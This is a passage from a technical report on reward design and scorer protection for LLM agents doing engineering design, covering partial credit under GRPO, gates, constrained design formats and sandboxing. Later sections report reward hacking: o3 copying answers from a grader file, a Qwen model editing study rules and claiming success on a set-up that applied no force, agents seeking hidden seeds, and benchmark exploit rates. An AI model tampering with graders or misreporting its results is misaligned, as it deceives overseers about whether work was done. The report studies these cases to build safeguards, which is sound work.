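If GRPO samples eight designs per group, the chance that at least one passes is 57% when 10% of designs pass, but only 7.7% when 1% do. At 1%, about twelve groups in thirteen contain only failures, so they provide no training signal under a pass/fail reward.

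The actual share of useful groups is often lower, because tasks differ in difficulty. If 20% of designs pass on half of the tasks and none pass on the other half, the average is still 10%, but only 42% of groups contain both passing and failing designs. Larger groups help, but the engineer has to generate and check more designs. When 1% of designs pass, it takes 84 designs per prompt to get back to 57%.

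Two remedies require fewer resources. An engineer can fine-tune the model first so that it fails less often, or give partial credit for passing early checks.

### NeutronGym's ladder

*NeutronGym*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has one of the clearest tests of partial credit. Its agents design instruments that direct a beam of neutrons at a sample to study its structure. A simulator called McStas traces random neutrons through each design and calculates what the detectors would record.

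In the main training task, the agent adjusts a neutron guide, a long channel with reflective walls. It chooses the entrance width, the exit width and the quality of the reflective coating. The beam's width and angular spread must both come within 5% of those produced by a hidden design. The agent has ten turns to propose values, read the simulation results and try again.

The reward depends on how far a design gets:

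| Highest check passed | Requirement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| 1. Syntax | Sets exactly the permitted parameters, within their limits, and passes the geometric checks | 0.25 |
| 2. Runtime | Completes a short simulation | 0.50 |
| 3. Structure | Completes the full simulation with at least 500 recorded events at the detector | $0.75 + 0.25\min(r, 2)$ |

The fourth level, called science, is the target, which a design reaches when $r$ exceeds 1. In the guide task, $r$ is the tolerance divided by the larger of the two relative errors. A beam that is 20% off has an $r$ of 0.25 and earns 0.81, one that is 10% off earns 0.875, and one that is 2.5% off earns the maximum of 1.25.

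A design that passes the first three checks scores at least 0.75, and one that fails any of them scores at most 0.50. The ladder keeps the main advantage of a gate, because a design that fails the third check gets no credit for simulated performance and so cannot use it to close this gap. The cap on $r$ also limits what an agent can gain from a flaw in the simulator's physics, since a design that appears to beat its target a thousandfold scores no more than one that appears to double it.

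### A limit from physics

Two of NeutronGym's six families of tasks ask for the most intense beam instead of a match. For these, the third check includes a limit based on a conservation law. Mirrors and pinholes can redirect neutrons, but they cannot pack them more densely in position and direction than the source does. The intensity $I$ at a detector therefore satisfies

$$I \leq \Phi\, A\, \Omega\, \Delta\lambda,$$

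where $\Phi$ is the brilliance of the source, $A$ is the detector's area, $\Omega$ is the range of directions it accepts, and $\Delta\lambda$ is the range of wavelengths. A design that exceeds this limit by more than 10% fails the check and earns 0.50.

The developers need the 10% margin because the simulation is random and slightly approximate. On the guide family, the best legitimate designs reached 0.93 to 0.99 of the limit, and the highest reading in a test of 56 extreme designs was 1.016. One legitimate design read 1.14 when the detector recorded only 250 events, but 0.99 with ten times as many simulated rays. NeutronGym now applies the limit only when the detector has recorded enough events.

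A limit like this requires no reference design or list of known exploits. A similar limit on the sunlight entering the box would have rejected the solar structures that seemed to yield four times as much as a flat panel. However, the limit cannot catch errors small enough to leave a design below it. A design with a simulated intensity of 0.95 of the limit would pass even if a flaw had inflated that intensity by 15%. The limit also does not affect the training results, which all come from matching tasks, where extra intensity earns nothing.

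### Training with and without the ladder

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 34 of 300 held-out guide tasks (11.3%), the same number as the larger Qwen3-32B. The developers recorded every turn of the small model's attempts at 300 training tasks, which produced about 2,810 situations. In each GRPO update, they took eight situations, sampled eight replies to each and scored every reply with the ladder. Training took 220 updates and about three and a half hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

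The trained model solved 230 of the 300 held-out tasks (76.7%), although these tasks had longer guides than any in training. A second run with a different random seed reached 69.0%. When the developers replaced the ladder with a pass/fail reward and kept everything else the same, the model solved only 50 tasks (16.7%).

The training records suggest why. With the pass/fail reward, replies in the same group received different rewards in a median of 0.33 of the eight groups per update, compared with five to seven groups with the ladder. If every reply had the same chance of passing, 0.33 groups in eight would correspond to roughly one pass in 190 replies.

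Suppose that none of eight designs passes, but four are 20% off and four are 10% off. With pass/fail, all eight get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. With the ladder, the designs that are 20% off get 0.8125 and those that are 10% off get 0.875. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this small difference becomes advantages of −1 and +1.

The same arithmetic can reinforce a poor design. If seven designs stop at the syntax check and one completes the short simulation, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures. When useless designs can pass an early check, training therefore reinforces them as strongly as it would a lone success, until a better design appears in the group.

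The pass/fail experiment removed credit for executability and credit for near misses on performance at the same time, so it cannot show which part of the ladder helped more. Every attempt by the untrained model already reached the third level, so the whole improvement in solved tasks came from better physics. This suggests that credit for near misses mattered more, although some individual replies may still have failed the early checks.

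The experiment also compares just two training runs. The 60-point gap between them is far larger than the eight points between the two seeds of the main run, but a different NeutronGym experiment shows how much a seed can matter. The developers trained one model on three families of tasks together, then repeated the run with only the seed changed. On one family, the solved share fell from 55.0% to 2.3%, about where the untrained model started. Both runs used the ladder, yet in the later part of the failed run only about two groups in eight contained any difference in reward. So partial credit does not guarantee differences in reward within a group, and the pass/fail run is worth repeating. Still, the count of useful groups makes the proposed explanation fairly convincing.

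Training separately on three other matching families also produced gains of 18 to 53 points, in one run each. The trained model solved 76 of the first 100 guide tasks, fewer than the larger models Claude Sonnet 5 (99) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (98) solved without this training.

The trained model compares more favourably with conventional optimisation. It solved 76.7% of the guide tasks, while a search that adjusted one parameter at a time solved 13.3% with the same budget of ten simulations. When the search started from values calculated with an optics formula, it solved 81.0%, which is not significantly different from the model's result. The model had received no such formula, so it seems to have learned much of the relevant optics from the reward.

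### Credit that fades as the model improves

Once nearly every design parses, a model learns little more from credit for parsing. In *ChipSeek*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025) train language models to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They reduce the rewards for early steps such as parsing as the model improves.

Each circuit goes through a chain of tests. A compiler checks the syntax, and a simulation then checks whether the circuit gives the right output in every test case. A synthesis tool tries to turn the code into a network of physical components. Each of these stages gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the circuit passes them all, the tools measure its power, delay and area, and compare each with a reference circuit:

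$$r_m = \frac{\text{reference value of } m}{\text{new circuit's value of } m}.$$

A circuit that uses half as much power as the reference scores 2 for power. A circuit that fails at one stage keeps the credit it has earned and gets zero for every later stage. Ending the evaluation at the failed stage and running the tests in parallel together cut the time needed to calculate rewards by 93.5%.

Chen and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then take a weighted sum, rather than adding up the rewards and calculating a single advantage. The ratios have no upper limit, so they could otherwise outweigh the rewards of 0 and 1. The weight for function is fixed. The weights for power, delay and area depend on what the prompt asks for and add up to 1.

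The weights for syntax and synthesis change during training, as does the weight for a further reward that checks the answer's format. If $\bar\mu_k$ is the share of answers in the current batch that earn reward $k$, the new weight is

$$\alpha_k^{\text{new}} = \beta\,\alpha_k^{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)(1-\bar\mu_k),$$

where $\beta$ controls how slowly the weight changes. If 40% of circuits compile, the weight for syntax moves towards 0.6, and if 95% compile, it moves towards 0.05.

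The weight corrects a side effect of GRPO's normalization. Without it, training would penalize each syntax error more heavily as such errors became rarer. Suppose seven of eight circuits compile. The failed circuit gets a syntax advantage of −2.65, and the others get +0.38. If the rest of the batch has the same success rate, the weight approaches 0.125, reducing these advantages to −0.33 and +0.05.

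The chain, like a gate, ranks a circuit that passes every stage above one that fails any stage, provided that both answers have the right format. The passing circuit scores at least as high on every reward except the one for format, so its weighted total is higher.

Credit for the early stages made little difference to the final success rate. On RTLLM v2.0, the full method produced a working circuit in 71.4% of attempts. Removing the syntax reward lowered this by 0.45 percentage points and removing the synthesis reward lowered it by 0.22, both small enough to be noise. Removing the reward for function cost 14.3 points. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on 29,127 examples, so most of its code may have compiled before reinforcement learning began. (Bhadra found that this benchmark's tests miss many faults, so some of the "working" circuits may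 not work.)

The last stage, which added rewards for power, delay and area, mainly improved efficiency. Chen and colleagues measured this by multiplying energy, delay and area into one score, on which lower is better and the reference circuits score 1. The full method averaged 0.81. A model trained only on the checks, without these rewards, averaged 1.91, although its success rate was only 1.4 points lower.

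Chen and colleagues also discard any prompt for which all eight answers earn the same reward. This saves computation but does not help with the hardest tasks, because a prompt whose answers all fail in the same way never contributes to training.

### Fine-tuning before the gate

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, kept a strict gate and improved the model first. Their models write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as diffusion and fluid flow. The reward is a product:

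$$R = V \times e^{-L_{\text{traj}}/T_{\text{traj}}} \times e^{-L_{\text{phys}}/T_{\text{phys}}}.$$

$V$ is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right arrangement, and 0 otherwise. $L_{\text{traj}}$ is the relative error against a hidden reference solution. $L_{\text{phys}}$ measures whether the solution satisfies the equation about as well as the reference does. The two $T$s determine how fast the reward falls as the errors grow. Programs that fail get no reward, and those that run get more reward the more accurate they are.

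Cai and colleagues measure physical consistency by comparing a solution's leftover error in the equation with that of the reference, so a solution that fits the equation much more closely than the reference does loses reward. If the reward simply favored the smallest leftover error, a program could get full marks on many equations by returning zero everywhere. The zero solution also has a relative error of 100% against any nonzero reference.

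This reward gives no partial credit below the gate, which would have been a serious problem for the original models. Only 17% of the programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B ran properly, and none met the accuracy standard. Cai and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model before GRPO on working solvers that covered 71 standard numerical schemes and eight families of equations. After both stages, 80% of its programs ran and 68% met the standard.

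A separate comparison shows the value of grading the programs that run. With a reward for validity alone, 58% of the model's programs met the standard, compared with 71% when the reward also included accuracy. On ten equations that were absent from training, the figures were 3% and 10%. The accuracy reward also raised the share of programs that ran on those new equations, from 29% to 45%, although validity was the only thing that the simpler reward measured. (The complete reward's 68% is no better than the 71% without the physical-consistency factor, so that factor did not clearly help on the familiar equations.)

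A model's own successes may not be good enough examples for fine-tuning. *NeutronGym* reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own successful attempts lowered its success rate from 40.3% to 31.3% on an earlier version of the tasks. The developers suggest that the model copied moves that worked in situations it could already handle and repeated them where they did not work. This experiment is weak evidence because it used mislabelled feedback. By contrast, the solvers used by Cai and colleagues showed the model how to do things it could not yet do.

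### Whether partial credit changes the goal

Extra reward can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If each step in the right direction earns 3 extra points, the cyclist does better by riding in circles forever, because each lap includes some of those steps. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998, when their simulated cyclist circled the starting point because it earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost none for riding away.

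Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The cyclist still gains points by approaching the goal, but loses them again by moving away. Without discounting, the extra points over a full lap add up to zero.

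The reason appears when the extra rewards are added up. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does this for an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and then stops. Let $U$ be the original total reward. The new total is

$$U_\Phi = U + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ does not depend on what the agent does. If the final potential is zero, the extra reward therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This identical ranking is the safe case in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy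 look best, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With little discounting, the agent prefers the first ending because the 1,000 points are never subtracted.

NeutronGym's ladder and ChipSeek's chain both break this condition. In NeutronGym's training, the model gives one reply, the ladder scores it and the attempt ends. A potential-based reward would have to give every ending a potential of zero, so its only contribution would be $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all eight replies. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this contribution would disappear. Partial credit can help GRPO only if it differs between final answers, and then the guarantee no longer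 applies.

NeutronGym's ladder still never ranks a single design above a better one, although it treats all designs with an $r$ above 2 as equal. But as with the simulator that ranked designs A, B and F correctly, the right order for single designs does not ensure the right order for policies that mix them. For example, a model whose designs are always 5.5% off never solves a guide task but scores 0.977 every time, which is higher than the 0.91 average of a model that just meets the tolerance in three cases out of five and is 50% off in the others.

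Something like this may have happened in NeutronGym. The model solved 50.0% of a separate set of tasks after 120 updates, 73.0% after 220 and 56.7% after 340, while its training reward kept rising. *NeutronGym* does not establish the cause, and the two measures also differed because the training reward scored single replies while the tests allowed ten turns. An engineer who uses partial credit should still decide when to stop training by counting solved tasks, because going by reward alone would have meant choosing the 340-update model over the 220-update one, which solved more tasks.

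### Hard and soft gates

A gate can also remove the training signal by excluding too many examples. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, found signs of this in a driving simulation. Their model, which is not an LLM agent, learns from recorded traffic to generate paths for simulated road users. A user can then ask for more of a quality such as safety.

To learn what safe driving looks like, the model needs a safety score for each recorded road user. With hard gates, only those who came within 5 metres of another or were less than 6 seconds from a collision received a score. Most were neither, so the model saw few examples of safe driving with a label attached. Lu and colleagues replaced the thresholds with gradual ones, which multiply the measured risk by

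$$e^{-c/2} \times e^{-t/3},$$

where $c$ is the distance in metres and $t$ is the time to collision in seconds. Everyone then gets a score, and those far from danger get a risk close to zero.

Asking for more safety changed the model's safety measure by 0.21 ± 0.22 with hard gates, which is indistinguishable from no change, and by 0.66 ± 0.10 with soft gates. Lu and colleagues caution that the two figures cover different groups of road users, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Stopped traffic does not seem to explain the soft-gate result, since road users kept 97.9% of their recorded speed. That check was needed because an earlier version of the model, when asked for gentler speeds, brought 76% of road users to a standstill.

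The soft gates are also flawed. Lu and colleagues write that a distant but fast-approaching vehicle keeps a high risk, but their formula gives it a low one. For a vehicle 20 metres away and one second from a collision, the formula multiplies the risk by about 0.00003. The old gate would have included this vehicle, because one second is below its six-second limit.

The driving gates select training examples and do not determine whether a design is valid. Softening an executability gate in the same way would recreate the problem with penalties, because a bracket with a wall slightly too thin would keep most of its score.

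An engineer can give failed designs partial credit without weakening that gate. For example, valid brackets could receive a reward between 1 and 2 according to their simulated score, while a bracket whose wall is too thin by a fraction $v$ receives $e^{-v/0.05}$, which is always below 1. A wall 2% too thin gets 0.67, and one 20% too thin gets 0.02. This difference gives GRPO a training signal even in a group with no valid designs, and neither bracket can outscore one that the workshop can make. The method requires a program that can measure the violation, so it can't grade a design that does not parse.

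## Limiting what the agent can submit and change

Gates, penalties and partial credit act on designs the agent has already submitted. An engineer can also act earlier, by restricting what the agent can write or by checking each design before the simulator runs. NeutronGym's tools, for example, validate an agent's parameter values before running a simulation. Such limits shrink $X$, the set of designs the agent can submit, towards the executable set $E$. A design that never reaches the simulator gets no score and uses no simulation time.

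### A stent described by 1,650 values

The stent agent from the start of this report works under such limits. A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. This one has five rings of zigzag magnesium struts, and a balloon expands it inside the vessel. The expansion strains the metal most at the crowns, the 60 bends of the zigzag. Magnesium tolerates less deformation than the usual alloys, so Starostina and colleagues asked the agent to lower the 90th percentile of the strain in the crowns.

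The agent can change the design only by writing a short file that sets dimensions such as the width of the struts, the length of the straight legs between crowns, and the position and size of small bumps on the edge of each crown. Each value has a permitted range, such as 0.76 to 1.10 mm for the shared strut width.

The agent then runs a checking tool on the file. The tool applies geometric rules. For example, the tip of a crown must be at least 0.57 mm wide, and the stent may contain no more metal than the original. The tool also builds the part in CAD. The build passes only if it produces a single valid solid that survives export and re-import and has a volume within 0.05% of what the file implies. The agent may run up to 60 checks, which don't count toward its simulation limit.

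Once a design passes the check, the agent can submit it, alone or with up to two others, and must predict the results. If any design in the round fails the check, the whole round is returned without using up any simulations. Otherwise, a fixed pipeline simulates each design for about two hours and scores it. A design that passes the check but crashes the pipeline uses up a simulation and counts as invalid, so the agent gains nothing by causing crashes.

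The system still needs a gate after the simulation, because some limits can't be checked from the geometry. The expanded stent must stay as wide inside as the original and must not shorten more than the original does. In the first round, all three designs passed the geometry check but then broke one of these limits.

The unit of a limit also matters, because a longer stent can shorten by a smaller percentage without being any better. The original stent is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. If a 41 mm stent also shortened by 1.33 mm, that would be only 3.2%. When Starostina and colleagues asked the model for a design in a single call, two of the three answers in which the part was identified as a stent made it longer. They therefore set the limit in millimetres.

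The agent lowered the strain measure by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, using $19.44 of model calls. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, lowered it by 10% from the same starting design with the same number of simulations. When the researchers rebuilt and remeshed the agent's best design, it scored 0.1088 and still met every limit. They also tested an earlier design by the agent in a more detailed model that includes crimping the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal. In that model, the strain measure was 14% lower than for the original design, compared with 25% lower in the simpler model, so the improvement was real but smaller than first measured.

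### A hardware budget for processor designs

*Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to design parts of a computer processor. One part, the prefetcher, guesses which data a program will need and fetches them early. Another, the branch predictor, guesses which way a program will go at its next decision. Larger memory tables usually make these guesses more accurate, but they take up chip area and use power. If the score measures only speed, the agent can keep raising it by adding memory.

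Agentic Architect prevents this with a budget, which it applies in the following order:

1. The model receives an earlier design with its score and feedback, and returns a complete new version in a prescribed format. It must also declare every memory structure in the design.
2. A program rejects answers that do not follow the format.
3. A hardware model estimates area and power from the declaration. In the main experiments, a candidate that exceeds the starting design by more than 30% in either is rejected before simulation.
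4. The simulator runs the remaining candidates on recorded programs. It also counts how often each structure is read or written, which allows a second check of the power.
5. Valid candidates get a score, such as instructions completed per clock cycle. Rejected ones get a negative score and an explanation.

The simulator's interface also limits the agent. A prefetcher can observe data requests and propose fetches, but it cannot enlarge the cache or speed up the processor.

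The best new prefetcher for the first-level cache made a single-core processor 4.9% faster than the best published design in the comparison did. Its extra area was 3.7% of that cache's area, so added hardware is unlikely to explain most of the gain. When the researchers rewarded speed per watt instead, the search produced a branch predictor that kept 97.6% of its starting design's speed in 10.6% of the area. The paper gives no results for a search without the budget, so it is unclear how much hardware an unrestricted agent would have added.

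The budget depends on accurate declarations, because each candidate lists its own structures and its own code prints the read and write counts. A design that left out a table would look smaller than it is. Kypriotis and colleagues describe no independent count, although they report no such omission. An omission could spread, because the search builds new designs from successful ones. Using a program to measure storage directly from the code would be safer.

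### Rules enforced outside the model

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) enforces its limits with scripts that run regardless of what the model does. Its agent chooses the energy equipment for an office building in Naples, including solar panels, batteries and heat pumps. The score is the total cost over 25 years, so lower is better.

The agent works inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and edits one configuration file with seven on/off switches and 18 sizes and efficiencies. When it tries to start the simulator, a script called a hook first checks that every value is within its allowed range and that the building has a source of heat. If either check fails, the hook blocks the launch, and the attempt does not count towards the agent's 50 simulations.

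After each simulation, a second hook records the design. It keeps the new design only if it meets all the demand for electricity, heating and cooling and costs less than the best so far. Otherwise it restores the previous file. Buonanno and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which a language model chose which solutions to keep and once discarded a better one.

The permitted ranges also rule out some physical impossibilities. One option is a unit that burns gas to produce both electricity and heat. Its electrical efficiency is capped at 0.32 and its thermal efficiency at 0.58, so the total never exceeds 0.90. Higher efficiency adds nothing to the modelled cost, and the best design sets both values to the maximum. If the file had accepted 0.6 for each, the agent could have got 1.2 units of energy from every unit of gas and scored better as a result.

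All three Claude models in the study found the same best design, which costs €3.53 million. Opus 5.5, the most capable of them, found it in all ten runs. The models typically came within 1% of that cost after 18 to 28 simulations. A conventional search with the same acceptance rule but random changes typically needed 192, and only half of its runs got that close. The models' best design was 0.23% cheaper than the best conventional one, so their advantage was mainly speed.

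### Good designs that the limits exclude

Let $F$ be the set of designs that the agent's file format can express. Since the agent can only choose from $F$,

$$\max_{x \in F \cap E} V(x) \;\leq\; \max_{x \in E} V(x).$$

A narrow format can therefore exclude the best executable design. Nobody sees this loss in the scores, because the excluded designs never get one.

The stent study gives some idea of its size. In the agent's format, a leg takes its width from its crown, so the agent can't thin the legs separately. Tosca moves points on the part's surface and doesn't have this restriction. Starting from a simple early design by the agent, it lowered the strain measure by another 14%, and about a third of its changes to the shape were on the legs. Independent leg widths were also first on the agent's list of changes it would have made if the format had allowed them.

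Asking for that list is an easy way to find out what a format excludes. During development, Starostina and colleagues extended the format several times in response to such requests, for example to add the bumps on the crowns. They changed it only between runs, so the agent could not widen its own limits while it was being scored. However, every new kind of part needs its own format, and writing that format is the largest share of the human work.

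A smaller problem in the same study, a plate with a hole in it, shows both the drawback and the benefit of such limits. A conventional optimiser that could change only the hole's two half-widths lowered the peak stress by 27%. Language models could also add up to eight smooth bumps to the hole's edge, and they lowered the peak stress by 27% to 47% across twelve runs. The four best runs were the only ones in which the model placed all eight bumps freely.

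But the smoothness of the bumps was itself a useful restriction. Tosca, which had no such restriction, created a sharp step in the edge that its coarse simulation could not resolve, so its result looked 13% better than it did on a finer mesh. The coarse simulation flattered the agents' designs by only 4–10%. Part of the difference comes from the format, which made it harder to exploit the kind of numerical error that produced the solar slivers. (The agents also knew that a finer mesh would judge them.)

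The allowed ranges can shape a result without anyone intending it. The best design for the office building has 2,000 square metres of solar panels and a 100 kWh battery, which are the largest values the file accepts. Buonanno and colleagues acknowledge that wider ranges, or a limit based on the actual roof, would change the result.

A rejection can also mislead the agent. In two runs with Sonnet 5.5, the agent tried a 750 kW heat pump early on, and the design failed because it left a little demand unmet. This happened because the building sometimes needed cooling and hot water at the same time, but the agent attributed it to peak cooling demand. It concluded that it needed 800 kW and did not reconsider, although a 700 kW pump would have been enough once it had added other sources of heat. Both runs ended with designs that cost about €136,000 more than the best one.

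Banning a specific method sometimes helps. When Kypriotis and colleagues started from a very simple rule for deciding which data to remove from a cache, the search kept arriving at a method that researchers had already published. After they banned that method in the prompt, the next search found a different one that performed better overall.

### Why the scorer must be out of reach

Every limit described so far assumes that the agent cannot change the program that enforces it. Let $R_c(x)$ be the reward that scoring code $c$ gives to design $x$. If $c$ is fixed, the agent can raise its reward only by changing the design. If it can also edit $c$, it can replace the code with a version that gives the maximum reward to everything:

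$$\max_{x,\,c} R_c(x) = R_{\max}, \quad \text{whatever the design } x.$$

A stricter executability check makes no difference, because the agent can replace that too.

An agent can also spoil the scoring by mistake. Starostina and colleagues asked six models to set up a complete simulation of a metal bar under tension, including the solver input, the script that reads the results, and the objective. Five of the models set it up correctly in 10 of their 11 sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In five sessions, its starting design never ran. In the other three, it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One of these set-ups applied no force to the bar.

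The same model made real improvements to a single stent crown when the researchers supplied the set-up, but it couldn't be trusted to build the test for its own designs. In one crown session, it edited the study's rules after a second copy of the model wrongly objected to a formula for the volume. The researchers told later agents not to edit the rules, but making the rules file read-only for the agents would be stronger protection.

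In AutoEnergyDesign, hooks enforce the ranges, but only an instruction protects the simulator, the cost figures and the hooks themselves from the agent. Buonanno and colleagues call this "a convention rather than a sandbox", since the agent could in principle have changed any file. They checked the records afterwards and found that no run had read or modified the protected files. One run broke a different instruction by retrying a rejected design.

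The main stent run was stricter. The agent's Python programs ran in a sandbox without network access. The agent could read the geometry code and past results there but not change them. It sent designs to the solver and received results, but did not operate the solver.

Read access is a smaller risk there, because the score comes from simulating the part and there is no answer to copy. In other tasks, read access can be as damaging as write access. For example, NeutronGym's guide task asks for a beam that matches the one a hidden design produces, so an agent that could read the hidden design could submit it.

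Random seeds need the same protection. If a simulation is partly random and the agent knows the seed, it can look for a design that does well with those random numbers. Even without the seed, picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky designs. When Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four of the best stent designs with a negligible change in thickness, all four scored slightly worse. An engineer can remove most of this luck by rescoring the finalists with a new seed or mesh.

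### How often agents exploit the scoring

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured the effect of such protection. The benchmark gives agents multi-step office and programming tasks, such as cleaning data, investigating logs and speeding up code. Each task has an honest solution, but the ordinary version of the environment also allows shortcuts. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to extract identifiers from a large log, but it found a file of the grader's data next to the log and copied the answers from it.

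The hardened version keeps such files away from the agent, protects the files used for scoring, verifies each step and rejects output that doesn't match a strict format. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit fell by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

These figures show that hardening removes opportunities for reward hacking, such as a file the agent could copy answers from, but not that it makes a model less inclined to take them. The models are also old, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current agents.

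Thaman also made the honest solutions harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Two models that had never used an exploit on the standard tasks did so on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, although either increase alone could be due to chance. Engineering design is often harder than these tasks, so an agent's not exploiting the scorer on easy problems is weak evidence that it won't do so on difficult ones.

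*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, sizing concrete buildings and reconstructing CAD models from drawings. Each task has a time limit of 4 to 18 hours. When an agent submits its work, the system freezes the required files and passes them to a separate verifier with no network connection. The verifier uses its own clean copy of the checking code and tests the work on cases the agent has never seen.

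Before the developers accepted a task, they told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them the verifier's source code. After the main experiment, language models read all 2,912 attempts for signs of cheating, and people checked each case that was counted. Of these attempts, 38 (1.3%) contained an exploit. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of any model, 5.3%, and ranked in the middle on overall performance.

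No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the agents could access only their own copies of the files. Attempts to recover hidden answers also failed, including GPT-6.1 Sol's search for the private seeds behind the test cases. Eight exploits earned some reward, but the developers set those scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points. The 1.3% figure comes from a well-protected environment, and the same agents might try or succeed more often where they can access the grader.

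Isolation did not stop agents from fitting their work to the cases they could see. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare scores on visible and hidden cases, the final work scored an average of 18 points higher on the visible ones. In most of these attempts, the agents had tuned their designs to the visible cases without cheating. When the researchers asked the agents to predict their scores on the hidden cases, the agents overestimated by an average of 21 points.

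An agent that designs against a simulator needs some feedback, so an engineer can't hide everything from it. In the aircraft task, for example, the agent can measure parts on a limited budget, write its own models of the physics and make a few practice flights, but it can't run the scoring simulator. That simulator flies the finished aircraft in 34 hidden conditions that vary in mission, wind and build quality. Only one of 112 attempts reached the developers' ceiling score.

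## Executable designs that still fail their purpose

Even if the agent cannot reach the scoring code and the gate rejects every design that cannot be built, the agent can still earn a high reward for a useless design, because an executability check does not test whether a design serves its purpose.

### Why a cube can win

In *ConCAD*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a CAD program for a part shown in a picture. They warn that rewarding such a model only for programs that execute pushes it towards trivial shapes like a cube.

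Suppose a program earns 1 if it runs and 0 if it crashes. If a faithful program for a complicated part runs nine times in ten and a program for a cube always runs, the faithful program averages 0.9 and the cube averages 1. Every hole or rib that the model adds is another chance to crash, so the reward favours leaving it out. It is plausible that a model trained with this reward would learn to produce cubes, but Zhai and colleagues report no such training run.

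Their own reward has two main parts and a small bonus for running:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{con}} + R_{\text{iou}}.$$

$R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the program runs and produces a solid with positive volume. $R_{\text{con}}$ depends only on the program's text. A pattern matcher lists features of the reference program, such as mirrored parts, repeated elements and proportions, and $R_{\text{con}}$ is the share of them that it also finds in the model's program. $R_{\text{iou}}$ is the overlap between the two solids after a script aligns them and scales them to match, or 0 if the program fails.

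Say the cube overlaps a third of the way with the real part and matches none of the features. It earns 0.43. A faithful program with an overlap of 0.8 and 80% of the features earns 1.14 when it runs and 0.24 when it crashes, so it averages 1.05 and beats the cube easily. (These figures are invented.)

Zhai and colleagues call $R_{\text{exec}}$ a gate, but they add it to the other terms, which makes it a bonus in the sense used earlier. Only the overlap term depends on execution. A program that crashes can still score up to 0.3 for its text, which is more than a running program gets if it matches no features and overlaps by less than 0.2. They intend the reward for crashed programs as partial credit.

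To see what each part contributes, they trained the same fine-tuned model with different combinations:

| Reward | Programs that fail | Overlap | Relations preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 1% | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Execution and overlap | 1% | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Execution and text | 1% | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| Execution, overlap and relations | 2% | 0.702 | 0.910 |
| Execution, text and overlap | 0% | 0.734 | 0.913 |

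The last column measures how many of the reference part's geometric relations, such as parallel faces and shared axes, the generated solid keeps. The complete reward gave the best results on all three measures. Rewarding the text without the overlap produced programs that kept these relations, but their shapes fit the reference worse than before training.

The differences are small, and Zhai and colleagues report no repeat runs. Oddly, training on overlap lowered the overlap. They blame sparse feedback, but about 99% of the starting model's test programs already ran, so few should have lacked an overlap score. The text reward seems to have helped in this experiment, for reasons that remain unclear.

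The relations measure can also mislead, because it covers only programs that run. Like any average over executable designs, it means little without the failure rate. Before any training, 98% of the small base model's programs failed, but the few that ran scored 0.850 for relations, slightly above the 0.837 scored by CAD-Coder, a specialised system with a failure rate of 2%.

On a harder set of parts, training improved the shapes, raising the overlap from 0.443 to 0.507, but the share of programs that failed to execute stayed at 23%.

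### Code that runs and scenes that are wrong

*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far code that runs can be from correct code. Its test, SimuScene, gives a model a description of a physical event, such as a ball leaving a ramp and landing on a bed of rubber pellets. The model then writes a Python program that should produce a video of the event.

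Success is measured at four points. The executable rate is the share of programs that run, the render rate is the share that produce a video, and the playable rate is the share whose video plays. Accuracy is the share whose video also matches every one of 4 to 12 statements about what should be visible, such as "the particle's speed decreases as it spirals upwards", as judged by a model that can watch video.

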